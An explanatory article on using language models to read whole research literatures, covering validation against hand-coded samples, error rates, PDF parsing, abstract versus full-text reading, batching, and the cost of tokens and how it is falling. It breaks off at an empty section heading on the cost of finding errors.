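# Reading Whole Research Literatures with Language Models: Cost, Reliability and Effects on Research Practice

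## What does it mean for a language model to read a whole literature?

Full-corpus reading means using a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to read every paper in a defined collection, or corpus, and answer the same questions about each. A corpus might be every paper from one conference series, or everything that mathematicians posted in a single year to arXiv, the free online archive where much of physics, mathematics and computer science appears first. The results are counts, tables of facts, and lists of papers that share a feature or a mistake. Until recently this work took trained assistants, so people mostly did it for a few hundred papers at a time, if at all.

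Research on text generation offers a typical case. People who build systems that summarise, translate or converse have long asked human judges to rate the output, and lately many have asked another language model instead. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tracks both practices in 14,171 papers published at four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three models were given the text of each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether people had evaluated the generated text. For every yes, the model also had to copy out a passage as evidence and list details such as the criteria used. The study used the majority answer, subject to a check by a fourth model. Among the 3,334 papers that met its definition of text generation, the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share with a model as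 judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

A search engine could not have produced those percentages, because it ranks papers or passages by how well they match a query and passes only the top few to the user, or to a model that writes an answer from them. That works when one good paper can answer the question. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, contrast the need to "find all" with the need to "find one". A tool that always fetches a fixed number of passages will undercount whenever more than that number are relevant. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) gives the example of finding the youngest candidate in a pile of CVs, which requires every CV.

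The contents of a summary vary with the paper, so a thousand single-paper summaries don't make a table that records the same information for each paper.

A table made by counting keywords is often misleading. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) searched 9,172 language-technology conference papers for those on long-form text generation. A filter for words such as "dialogue" and "summarize" kept 92% of them. Models then read the remaining papers and voted on what each was about, which left only 39% of the original 9,172. Such words also appear in papers on other topics. Citation counts have a similar weakness because they record that one paper mentions another, but not why.

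Most projects that read a "whole" literature narrow it first, because the cost of reading rises in proportion to length. Providers price model use in tokens, units of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word, and a literature can be very large. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026), a data service for AI agents, indexes 2,949,129 arXiv papers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) matched 34 keywords against titles and abstracts and had a model read only the papers that matched, partly because processing everything would have been expensive. They compared the result with a random sample from the same conferences and years. The frequencies of the recorded answers differed by at most 5.2 percentage points on average, which seems tolerable for studying broad trends but less so for small differences.

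### Four jobs, from easy to hard

Whatever the job, someone first has to write a codebook, which lists the questions, allowed answers and decision rules that the human or machine reader applies to each paper. Mei and colleagues' codebook has 37 questions, which vary greatly in what the reader must do to answer them.

Screening is the easiest task. It means deciding whether a paper belongs in the study, and the title and abstract are often enough. Extraction means recording what a paper says, such as its sample size or how many people rated the output. The paper states these details, but often after the first page, which is why the framework in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) supplies the full text at this stage.

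To classify papers, a reader has to sort them into categories that their authors may never have used, such as whether the human raters were experts or whether the purpose was to build a dataset or to test a model. Even experienced people disagree on such questions. When Mei and colleagues compared their trained coders' answers with those agreed by the lead authors, the two matched on 81% of yes-or-no questions, 69% of questions with one choice from several options, and 53% of those that allowed several choices. Agreement fell partly because more options leave more ways to differ. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected from chance, changed little (0.51, 0.52 and 0.46). The comparison covered only five papers.

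Judging correctness is the hardest job, because the answer isn't on the page and the reader has to redo the calculation or find the gap in the proof. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, assembled 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and the best model they tried found 21.1% of them. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a subset of 26 mathematics and computer science papers from the same collection. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the subset includes only faulty equations and proofs, not the duplicated figures that dominate the full set. Researchers can also test this skill with planted errors, which they insert into a paper to see whether a reader finds them.

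### Keeping score

Researchers measure a model's accuracy by comparing its answers with a reference standard, which here means a set of answers, usually from human experts. The term comes from medicine, where, as *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains, studies of a medical test compare its results with a reference standard. Researchers should set aside some of the papers with reference answers as a validation set, which they don't look at while writing their prompts (the instructions to the model) and use only to measure accuracy. In *Assessment of transparency indicators across the biomedical literature*, Serghiou, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) show why this matters. They built several of their text-matching rules to get every one of 499 hand-coded articles right, so a perfect score on those articles couldn't show how well the rules worked on others, and they tested the rules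 again on a fresh set of articles.

In a hypothetical example, experts and a model each check the same 100 papers for calculation errors. A flag is the model's unconfirmed report that a paper contains such an error.

| | Experts: error | Experts: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the paper | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Model does not flag it | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the true share of papers with the problem, 10 in 100. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model finds: 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 of 17, or 47%. The false positive rate is the share of sound papers that the model flags anyway, 9 of 90, or 10%. It's easy to hear "a 10% false positive rate" and assume that nine flags in ten are right. In this table more than half are wrong, because sound papers outnumber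 faulty ones nine to one. (They also push the apparent error count from 10 up to 17.)

Higher recall tends to come with lower precision. Cochrane, the organisation best known for reviews of medical evidence, advises reviewers to aim for high recall in their searches and accept low precision, since a person will remove the irrelevant papers afterwards. Yang and colleagues made the same choice. On 110 papers that people also coded, their models' answers on human evaluation had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.75. All 110 had already passed the models' own test for being about text generation, so that recall doesn't account for papers the test wrongly rejected. To check for those, Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample of 120 rejected papers, and both human checkers agreed with the rejection in 117.

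Even careful researchers sometimes misuse the terms for error rates. Mei and colleagues inspected 50 papers that their models had rejected for lacking human evaluation, found that 3 did include it, and called this a false negative rate of 6%. But 6% is the share of inspected rejections that were wrong. A false negative rate is usually the number of missed papers divided by the number of all papers that had human evaluation.

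### When is a sample enough?

Reading the whole corpus is a census, but a random sample is enough to answer many questions. Wallach, Boyack and Ioannidis (2018), in *Reproducible research practices, transparency, and open access data in the biomedical literature*, read 149 randomly chosen articles and found that 65.1% carried a statement about conflicts of interest, with a 95% confidence interval from 56.8% to 72.6%. That sample is large enough to answer whether most biomedical papers carry such a statement. Increasing the sample to 499 articles, as Serghiou and colleagues did by hand, narrows the margin of error to about four percentage points either way. That margin hardly depends on whether the literature holds ten thousand papers or ten million.

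Serghiou and colleagues also ran their rules over 2.75 million open-access articles. They found conflict-of-interest statements in 68.6% of them, against 68% in the hand-coded sample. This match is partly luck, so it doesn't show that the census was unnecessary. The sample covered 2015 to 2018, while the census went back to 1959, and on open-access articles from 2015 to 2019 alone, the rules gave 80%. The census also showed the share of articles with such statements rising from almost zero in 1990 to about 90% in 2020, and it broke the figures down across more than 10,000 journals, which a sample of 499 articles is too small to do.

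Small subfields raise the same problem. Question answering makes up 13.9% of Yang and colleagues' 3,334 papers, or about 77 a year. They report that human evaluation has plummeted in this subfield. A one-in-ten sample would have included about eight of its papers a year, too few to tell whether the drop was real or due to chance.

Small samples can also miss rare events. Fortune (2026) reported on researchers who looked for references to non-existent works in biomedical papers. They found at least one such reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and in one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A random sample of 149 papers would have had about a 5% chance of including even one affected paper in 2023 and about a 42% chance in early 2026, so samples of that size would not have revealed the tenfold rise.

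Sometimes researchers need the papers themselves. In *Extracting Published Discussions of 13,616 Galaxies with Language Models*, Koblischke and Bovy (2026) wanted to let astronomers look up any galaxy and see what had been written about it. Existing databases link galaxies to papers but don't distinguish a real discussion from a line in a catalogue. Agents running GPT-5.5 (an agent is a model that can use tools, here to search a paper and copy from it) went through 87,899 papers for about $12,600. Of the 13,616 galaxies they found, 69% had only one recorded discussion, so a reader who sampled a tenth of the papers would have missed about nine in ten of those galaxies. Koblischke and Bovy checked 120 records by hand and judged 118 correct. Their source collection held only about half of the astronomy papers on arXiv, so a galaxy missing from the list may still have been discussed in a paper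 outside the collection.

Even when a model reads every paper in a literature, people still have to code a sample by hand to create the reference standard. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that coding 41 papers took about €6,300 of staff time, or some €150 a paper. Their model then extracted data from 1,603 papers.

### Before language models, and just after

Systematic reviews are the oldest form of this work, and they are slow. A team sets a question, searches widely, screens the results and copies the relevant facts into a form. Often two people code each paper separately and then resolve their disagreements.

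Rule-based programs were fast but could extract only narrow kinds of information. The best known is statcheck, which Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran on 30,717 articles for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). Psychologists usually report a p-value, which gauges how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, alongside the test statistic and degrees of freedom from which it can be calculated. The program converts an article to plain text, finds results reported in the standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It allows for rounding, so "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" passes even though a t of exactly 2.0 would give p = .055, because the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05. Half of the papers with such tests had at least one p-value that didn't match, and in one paper in eight the mismatch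 may have changed whether a result counted as significant.

Nuijten and colleagues left out the usual inferential statistics because they had covered every article they meant to describe. But statcheck didn't pick up every result. In 49 articles that other researchers had already coded by hand, it found 67.5% of the test results. It missed results in tables and results where the author had put an extra number in the middle of the reported string. A language model doesn't need results to follow a fixed template, and it can attempt questions that nobody knows how to write as a rule.

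Late in 2024, news outlets warned that black plastic utensils contained worrying amounts of flame retardant. The study behind the warning had an arithmetic error, and the true figure was a tenth of the safety limit. People soon showed that a language model could have caught the error in seconds. The episode prompted the software engineer Steve Newman to found the Black Spatula Project, an early public attempt to learn how many errors models can detect in papers and how serious those errors are. Volunteers tested prompts on models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, at a cost of 15 cents to several dollars a paper, according to Heise's *No more calculation errors?*. By early 2025 they had covered around 500 papers and were contacting the authors privately. A second project, YesNoError, went through more than 37,000 papers in two months and posted possible errors on a public website,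 most of them before any human had checked them.

Heise puts the Black Spatula Project's rate of false alarms at around 10%, which could mean the share of flags that were wrong or the share of error-free items that were flagged. lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors* quotes clearer wording from Nature, that the system "is wrong about an error around 10% of the time". This is a share of flags, so precision was about 90%. In the table above, that would mean about one false alarm beside the eight genuine errors, instead of the nine that came from a false positive rate of 10%. Each flag still had to go to someone who knew the subject, and Newman told Nature that finding those people was the project's greatest bottleneck.

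## How is a full-corpus reading carried out?

Most full-corpus readings go through the same stages. Researchers collect the papers, convert them to plain text, write a codebook, adjust their prompts on a few papers with known answers and measure accuracy on others. They then discard irrelevant papers with a cheap filter, have the model answer the questions about the remaining papers and count the answers. A mistake at one stage is often invisible at the next. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei and colleagues' study of human evaluation, is a good worked example because they published their prompts and their accuracy on each question, including the poor scores.

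### Collecting the papers

Few teams build a corpus from scratch. Besrour and Färber (2026) released unarXive 2024, which contains the text of 2,283,685 arXiv papers from January 1991 to December 2024. About 53% are in physics, 22% in computer science and 20% in mathematics, and more than 99% are in English. Some submissions from those years must be missing, although Besrour and Färber describe the corpus as complete, because arXiv had already received 2.4 million by the end of 2023. Some of the missing papers were probably uploaded only as PDFs, since the corpus was built from LaTeX, the source code in which most arXiv authors write. A fixed corpus also goes out of date quickly. By 12 March 2026, arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page (2026) listed a total of 2,983,243 articles, about 700,000 more than the corpus contains.

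Outside arXiv, full text is harder to get. In *Affinage*, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026) had models summarise what the literature shows about each human gene, and could obtain the full text of about 46% of the papers cited. Many abstracts are also missing. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) reports that 45.5% of the works in the May 2024 version of OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, had no English abstract. One reason is that OpenAlex lacks abstracts from Elsevier and Springer Nature journals unless the article is open access. A count based on the available text will therefore over-represent open-access and English-language work.

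The search can also miss papers. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman mainly searched for gene names in titles, and they point out that a key paper whose title doesn't name the gene may never enter the corpus. Their later checks can't catch this, because they cover only the papers the model received.

### From page to text

A PDF stores how a page looks, and usually contains little information about which characters belong to which column, table or equation. A program called a parser has to work that out. In two-column papers it sometimes merges lines from neighbouring columns, a problem that *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) describes.

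In *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs*, Horn and Keuper (2025) placed about 2,000 formulas on artificial pages, ran 21 parsers on them, and had a language model score the results from 0 to 10. The best parser scored 9.76. They did the same with 451 tables from arXiv papers in *Beyond String Matching* (2026), where the best score was 9.55. The free parser GROBID came last both times, with 5.70 for formulas and 2.10 for tables.

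Mei and colleagues used the parser GROBID. It probably did limited harm to their study, since authors tend to describe payment, recruitment and ethics review in ordinary sentences. It would have caused serious problems for a study that collected results from tables.

Small errors in parsing tables can matter more than large ones. Horn and Keuper show a table in which 1.12 became 112 and another value lost its minus sign. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often skipped a table altogether but copied the others almost perfectly, while GPT-5 mini made partial errors in many tables. Missing tables are usually less of a problem for corpus work, because researchers can count them, whereas wrong numbers are hard to tell from correct ones.

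Starting from LaTeX avoids much of this. unarXive 2024 keeps each equation as its original LaTeX code. But it replaces figures and tables with their captions, so a model reading the corpus can't take a number from a results table. Besrour and Färber also warn that unusual source files can produce wrong section boundaries and damaged notation.

### Abstract or full text?

Abstracts are short, easy to obtain and already plain text, but whether they're enough depends on the question. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, had a model read the abstracts of about 227 million works to find those that used AI as a research method. They then compared two readings of 347,522 articles from the journal PLOS ONE. Reading the abstracts identified 2.1% of the articles as using AI, and reading the methods sections identified 7.6%.

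The gap also affects trends. According to the abstracts, the share rose from 1.1% in the years up to 2019 to 4.6% in 2020–2024. According to the methods sections, it rose from 5.6% to 12.4%. Castro-Torres and colleagues conclude that their findings about change over time hold. Both sources do show an increase, but it is fourfold in the abstracts and little more than a doubling in the methods sections. The 7.6% figure may also not be the true value, since they didn't check the full-text answers for false positives.

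Di Bernardo and Cheeseman gained less from full text. In a test on 100 difficult and ordinary genes, it produced 16.2% more findings than abstracts but used about 15 times the tokens. A language model compared the summaries written from each version and rated them about equal (20 wins for full text, 33 ties, 24 losses). Di Bernardo and Cheeseman had the full text of fewer than half of the papers, which may have limited the gain. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) similarly found that plain-language summaries of biomedical papers were at least as good when written from abstracts, and took about a fifth of the time to produce. These results are consistent with each other if abstracts generally state a paper's findings but often omit its methods.

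Reading only abstracts can distort comparisons between fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), models scored journal articles once from the full text and once from only the title and abstract. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored deep-learning articles relatively higher and food-quality articles relatively lower when it had only the title and abstract.

As a compromise, Mei and colleagues sent the model each paper's abstract and introduction, plus any sections that contained words such as "annotator" or "Likert". Some papers may describe their raters only in a section without any of those words. The model doesn't receive that section, so it answers "no", and that answer looks the same as a "no" for a paper that doesn't describe its raters at all.

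### Writing the codebook and the prompts

To write their codebook, two of the authors separately coded five papers, discussed their disagreements and revised the questions. They did this for four rounds, using new papers each time. Some of the resulting rules are a little arbitrary but necessary. For instance, if a paper describes several human evaluations, the coder records only the first.

The codebook then has to be turned into a prompt, and Mei and colleagues introduced some discrepancies at this step. They told their human coders to be lenient and give credit for any information, but told the model to be "conservative" and to answer "NA" or "No or N/A" when unsure. One question asked the coders whether a paper described the instructions given to its raters, while the prompt asked for the full text of those instructions. The model matched the human answers on that question 50% of the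 time, no better than chance. The lists of subject areas also differed, with journalism only on the coders' list and finance only on the model's. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have been correct answers to a different question from the one the coders answered.

Researchers next adjust the prompts using a small set of papers with known answers. Mei and colleagues used 26 papers for this, and apparently used the same 26 to choose between three models. GPT-4o-mini did best, ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 26 papers, a single paper changes the score on a question by almost four percentage points, so small differences between prompts or models may be due to chance.

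Castro-Torres and colleagues checked how much the wording of their prompt mattered by running three versions, one without examples of AI methods, one with fixed examples and one with randomly chosen examples. The main trends appeared in all three, which suggests that they do not depend on the choice of examples. The check would not have revealed an error common to all three versions.

### What does a threshold of 0.75 permit?

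For validation, Mei and colleagues took a separate set of 125 papers, 25 from each of their five human coders, and compared the model's answers with the coders' on 31 questions. They decided to report the model's results only for questions on which more than 75% of its answers matched, and 13 questions met that threshold.

A question can pass this test with almost a quarter of its answers wrong. With 125 papers, a score of 0.76 also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and only two or three papers separate it from the questions that failed with 0.74. The human answers contain mistakes too, so some mismatches aren't model errors.

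Rare features cause a worse problem. If hardly any papers have a feature, a program that always answers "no" will be right nearly every time. The table compares the model with such a program on seven of the questions that passed.

| Does the paper report this about its human evaluation? | Hand-coded papers that do | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculation of the sample size needed (power analysis) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
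| Removal of poor-quality ratings | 6% | 94% | 90% |
| Standard errors or similar statistics | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Ethics review | 11% | 89% | 88% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| Payment | 29% | 71% | 78% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% | 54% | 78% |

The model's most useful result is probably the 78% in the last row, although that is one of its lowest scores in the table. It scored 90% on the removal of poor-quality ratings, but a program that always answers "no" without reading the papers would have scored higher. Recall and precision would have revealed this problem, because such a program has a recall of zero. Gaps of a point or two mean little, since the shares come from all 284 papers that people coded in full and the accuracies come from the 125.

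A simple accuracy score also doesn't show whether the errors push a count up or down. Mei and colleagues report that the share of papers at one conference in which people and a language model judged the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, which they describe as a rise. The model reading the papers scored 0.76 on the question used to produce these figures. That question depends on an earlier one, whether the paper used a model as a judge at all, which scored 0.72 and failed the threshold. They also hand-coded papers only from 2024 and 2025, so they never measured the reading model's accuracy on papers from 2023. Their validation therefore can't establish whether the change is real.

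None of this undermines the study's main finding, that papers often leave out basic details of their human evaluations, because that finding comes from the 284 papers that people coded. Mei and colleagues present the model's answers as supplementary.

Researchers who want to measure accuracy on a rare feature can add more papers that seem to have it to the hand-coded sample. Castro-Torres and colleagues chose 911 abstracts for hand-coding so that the model had labelled about a third as using AI, far above the share in the whole corpus. Such a sample gives a much better estimate of precision. But it overstates recall unless the researchers weight the groups back to their true sizes, because it contains too few of the papers the model labelled as lacking the feature, which is where any missed cases would be.

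### Filtering before the expensive reading

A filter's mistakes carry over into later analysis. The models' vote left Mei and colleagues with 1,891 papers that seemed to involve both long-form text generation and human evaluation. When people checked 356 of these, 72 failed to meet one or both criteria. About a fifth of the filtered set therefore didn't belong, yet the trend analysis used all 1,891 papers.

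Mistaken rejections are harder to count. The check of 50 rejected papers found three errors, which suggests that the filter wrongly removed about 100 of the 1,729 papers it rejected for lacking human evaluation, though three errors are too few for a firm estimate. Mei and colleagues report no such check on the 4,788 papers that the models rejected for not being about long-form generation.

Models can do the searching as well. Most semantic search systems convert each document once into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare those lists when someone makes a query. In *Large-Scale Semantic Search Without Embeddings*, Fergus Finn proposes asking a model about every document instead. Finn considers a collection of about 2.4 million arXiv abstracts. The model first answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether each abstract is relevant to the user's question, then ranks the relevant ones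 by comparing them in pairs. The filter comes first because ranking the whole collection this way would take roughly 50 million comparisons.

Finn's example run is much smaller. A keyword search selected 200 papers that mentioned "time series forecasting", and the program cut each abstract to 500 characters. The model filtered these down to 54 papers and ranked them in 362 comparisons. The whole process took just over two minutes. The top ten titles look sensible. The post shows that the method runs, but it doesn't measure how many good papers the method missed because of the keyword search, the shortened abstracts or the filter.

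Finn also has a commercial interest in the idea. The *About Me* page on the same site lists Finn as chief technology officer of Doubleword, which names Finn among its founders. The company sells the discounted processing service that the demonstration used, and the post invites readers to sign up for it.

### One paper per call, or many?

Each request to a model is a call, and a call can contain one text or hundreds. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of texts per call affects accuracy, using eight models and 3,962 tweets that people had already coded. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when the number of tweets per call rose from 1 to 100. At 250 or more, two OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points. For the older models in *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), calls with more than one text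 were more accurate than single-text calls in more than half of the set-ups.

These results don't transfer easily to research papers, because a hundred tweets contain less text than many single papers. Sharing instructions would also save less. Pipal and colleagues used about 2,300 tokens of instructions for four questions, far more than a tweet contains, so sending them once for 25 tweets removes most of the cost. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, sharing those instructions would save less than a fifth.

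Asking several questions in one call helps more with long texts, because the model then processes the paper once instead of once per question. Pipal and colleagues found that asking up to 10 questions together lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for seven of the eight models. With 25 questions, those seven lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points. A prompt of the same length with only four questions did as well as the short version, so the number of questions caused the loss, not the amount of text. Mei and colleagues divided their questions into five groups of 6 to 15.

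*PromptPack* (2026), which describes a system for labelling advertisements, warns that a model given many texts in one call may mix them up or invent labels that aren't on the list. The system gives every item an identifier that must appear beside its answer. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) recommends trying several batch sizes and choosing the largest that keeps accuracy at or above 95%, provided that errors aren't concentrated towards the end of the batch. For most projects, this suggests grouping abstracts and sending full papers one at a time.

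### Answers, failed runs and totals

Free-form answers are hard to count, so researchers require a fixed format. Mei and colleagues asked for one labelled answer per question, with a short quotation or paraphrase as the reason. An exact quotation is more useful than a paraphrase because a simple program can check that it appears in the paper. When matching tables, Horn and Keuper used the model's answer only to locate a passage and then copied the passage from the original text, which ruled out fabricated passages.

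Castro-Torres and colleagues had the model copy out the sentences that described a study's methods, then classify the methods in those sentences in a second call. This reduced false positives from passing mentions of AI, but some remained, including reviews that discussed AI without using it and phrases such as "artificial limb". A quotation can be genuine and still not support the answer. Quotation also can't verify a "no", because when a paper leaves something out there is no passage to quote. To find missed cases, someone has to check a sample of the papers marked "no".

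Some calls return a malformed answer or a refusal. Mei and colleagues checked automatically that each answer had the right form, such as a number where the question asked for one, and reran the prompt up to two more times if it didn't. This check doesn't catch wrong answers that have the right form. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman examined 382 genes that had an entry in a standard database but for which their system had written nothing. In 320 cases the literature didn't support the database entry, in 42 the system had missed real evidence, and in 20 the model had refused on safety grounds. If refusals cluster in one subject, dropping those papers will bias the totals.

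When a model doesn't return a usable answer, it's safest to record that as a failure. The code that Finn published instead counts an empty reply as "not relevant" and, in the ranking step, counts any reply that isn't clearly "A" as a vote for "B".

The same issue arises when researchers add up the answers. Mei and colleagues instructed the model to answer "No or N/A" when a paper didn't report a detail, when the question didn't apply, and when the answer was uncertain. All three cases then look like poor reporting, which favours the study's conclusion. Besrour and Färber handle a similar gap better. They could link only 51.2% of the citations in unarXive 2024 to a known work, and they tell users to treat the rest as unknown.

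Castro-Torres and colleagues calculate AI use as a share of the works that report any research method, so the calculation excludes any paper whose method the model fails to detect.

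## What does it cost to read everything, and how fast is that falling?

The cost of a full-corpus reading comes from a short formula:

cost = papers × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × passes

Input tokens are the text the model receives, mainly the paper and the questions, and output tokens are the text it writes. A pass is one reading of the whole corpus, so asking the questions in two separate rounds costs roughly twice as much.

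The 2.28 million papers in unarXive 2024 would contain about 32 billion input tokens if the average paper runs to 14,000 tokens, or about 10,500 words. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna (its cheapest GPT-6 model), $2 for GPT-6 Sol and $10 for GPT-6 Astra (its flagship). For all three, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

The answers to a codebook are short, perhaps 500 tokens a paper. But many current models also reason before they answer, and providers charge for that reasoning as output, even though the user may never see it. The table uses an illustrative figure of 5,000 reasoning tokens a paper.

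| Model | Input | Answers | Reasoning | Total for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $3,200 | $600 | $5,700 | $9,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $64,000 | $11,000 | $114,000 | $189,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $319,000 | $57,000 | $570,000 | $946,000 |

A researcher who budgeted from the input price alone would underestimate the cost by a factor of three. The amount of reasoning is also hard to predict, because it depends on the papers, the questions and the model's effort setting, which for Astra runs from "low" to "max". It's safer to measure token use on a few hundred papers first.

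### Discounts, and one surcharge

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, batch processing costs half the standard rate. A batch job may take hours, but that hardly matters when nobody is waiting for an individual answer. The discount would reduce the Astra total to about $473,000, and the same discount on Luna would reduce that total to less than $5,000.

Caching lowers input costs when several calls begin with the same text. The provider charges 1.25 times the normal input price to process and store the text, then a tenth of the normal price each time a later call reuses it. Mei and colleagues divided their questions into five groups, which means sending each paper five times. On Sol, five full-price passes over unarXive would cost $319,000 in input. With caching, the first pass would cost $80,000 and the other four about $6,400 each, for a total of about $105,000. The researcher has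 to put the paper before the questions in the prompt, because only an identical opening can be reused, and send the five calls close together, before the stored copy expires. OpenAI lists cached input for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol at a twentieth of the normal price in its office and coding products.

Very long prompts also carry a surcharge. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 input tokens, Astra's input price doubles and its output price rises by half for the entire request. Twenty papers of 14,000 tokens each exceed that limit, so sending many papers in one call can cost more than sending them separately.

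### How does that compare with people?

A person who spent one hour on each paper would need 2.28 million hours, or about 1,100 working years at 40 hours a week with no holidays. Careful coding would be more expensive still, at about €340 million if each paper cost the roughly €150 that Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated for their own hand-coding. The realistic human alternative is to read a sample of a few hundred papers, so the comparison mainly shows what was previously out of reach, not how much money is saved.

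Real projects have cost more per paper than the figure in the Luna row. CatalystNeuro, a neuroscience data software company, checked about 10,000 candidate papers to measure how often later publications reuse datasets from a public archive of brain recordings. Its August 2026 article *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* put the cost of a full pass at a little over $100, or about one cent a paper. Koblischke and Bovy's galaxy project cost about 14 cents a paper. It used agents, which make several calls per paper and usually resend much of the earlier text with each call, so the model can process parts of a paper many times in one reading.

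At those two rates, reading all of unarXive would cost between $23,000 and $320,000. An individual researcher could pay the CatalystNeuro bill without a grant, but probably not even the lower of these amounts.

### Why isn't the price per token enough?

Researchers can't tell from a model's list price how many tokens it will use or how good its answers will be. CatalystNeuro reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 33.9 at low effort and 50.1 at the "xhigh" setting on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. A token costs the same at either setting, but the model scores higher at "xhigh" because it reasons for longer, and the user pays for the extra tokens.

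Trends in token prices are misleading too, because they don't account for changes in quality. Suppose a provider sells a model for $2 per million tokens, then replaces it a year later with a much better one at the same price. A smaller model can now probably match the old one for far less. For someone planning to read a corpus, the relevant price is the lowest one that buys accurate enough answers.

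*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares several ways of measuring the change in list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of an individual model fell by about 7% a year. Among models of equal ability, as estimated from public benchmark scores, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so someone who always used a typical current model would have paid slightly more per token, for better answers.

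Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models went on sale. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026. The period measured also ends before 22 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the price of their predecessors or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*).

The research group Epoch AI estimates a much faster decline. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. A shorter account by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives an example. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score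 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

The cost of matching a score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The rate of decline also varies by subject, from a seven- to tenfold drop a year on games to a 16- to 19-fold drop on mathematics.

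Earlier estimates vary just as widely. In March 2025 Epoch AI found that costs were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the factor at 5 to 10.

### Thirteenfold or 40%?

If prices fall 40% a year, a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much after a year, far less than thirteen times. But the two estimates measure different things. Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, counting the tokens each model needs. Zhu averages the price of tokens, rather than of finished work, across all the models on sale, including the expensive ones.

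Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but the results don't show whether the price rose or fell, mainly because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch AI's cheapest routes, so they aren't evidence against Epoch's thirteenfold figure.

For corpus reading, Epoch AI's measure seems the better guide, because a researcher can choose the cheapest model that is good enough. CatalystNeuro's experience supports this. At March 2026 prices, the same pass over 10,000 papers at the same level of ability would have cost several thousand dollars, and a year before the August post no model of that ability was on sale. In the wider data that CatalystNeuro took from Artificial Analysis, the cost of one level of ability fell from $1.22 a task in February to 2.2 cents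 in August, a factor of 56. This may be an unusually steep case, since the post's summary gives a typical fall of about thirtyfold over a full year.

All of these figures rely on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of newer models. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that tie the ability scale together and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years. That would happen if test questions had leaked into the newer models' training data, in which case some cheap models are less capable than their scores suggest and part of the measured fall in cost isn't real. Answering exam questions or solving chess puzzles is also different from finding a sample size in a paper, so a team still has to test whether a cheaper model is good enough for the team's own task.

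If prices fall 47% a quarter, a team could save money by waiting, since a $10,000 reading would cost $5,300 three months later. But Zhu's results suggest that prices fall in steps when new models appear, so a team could wait half a year and see no drop.

### What does it cost to find errors?

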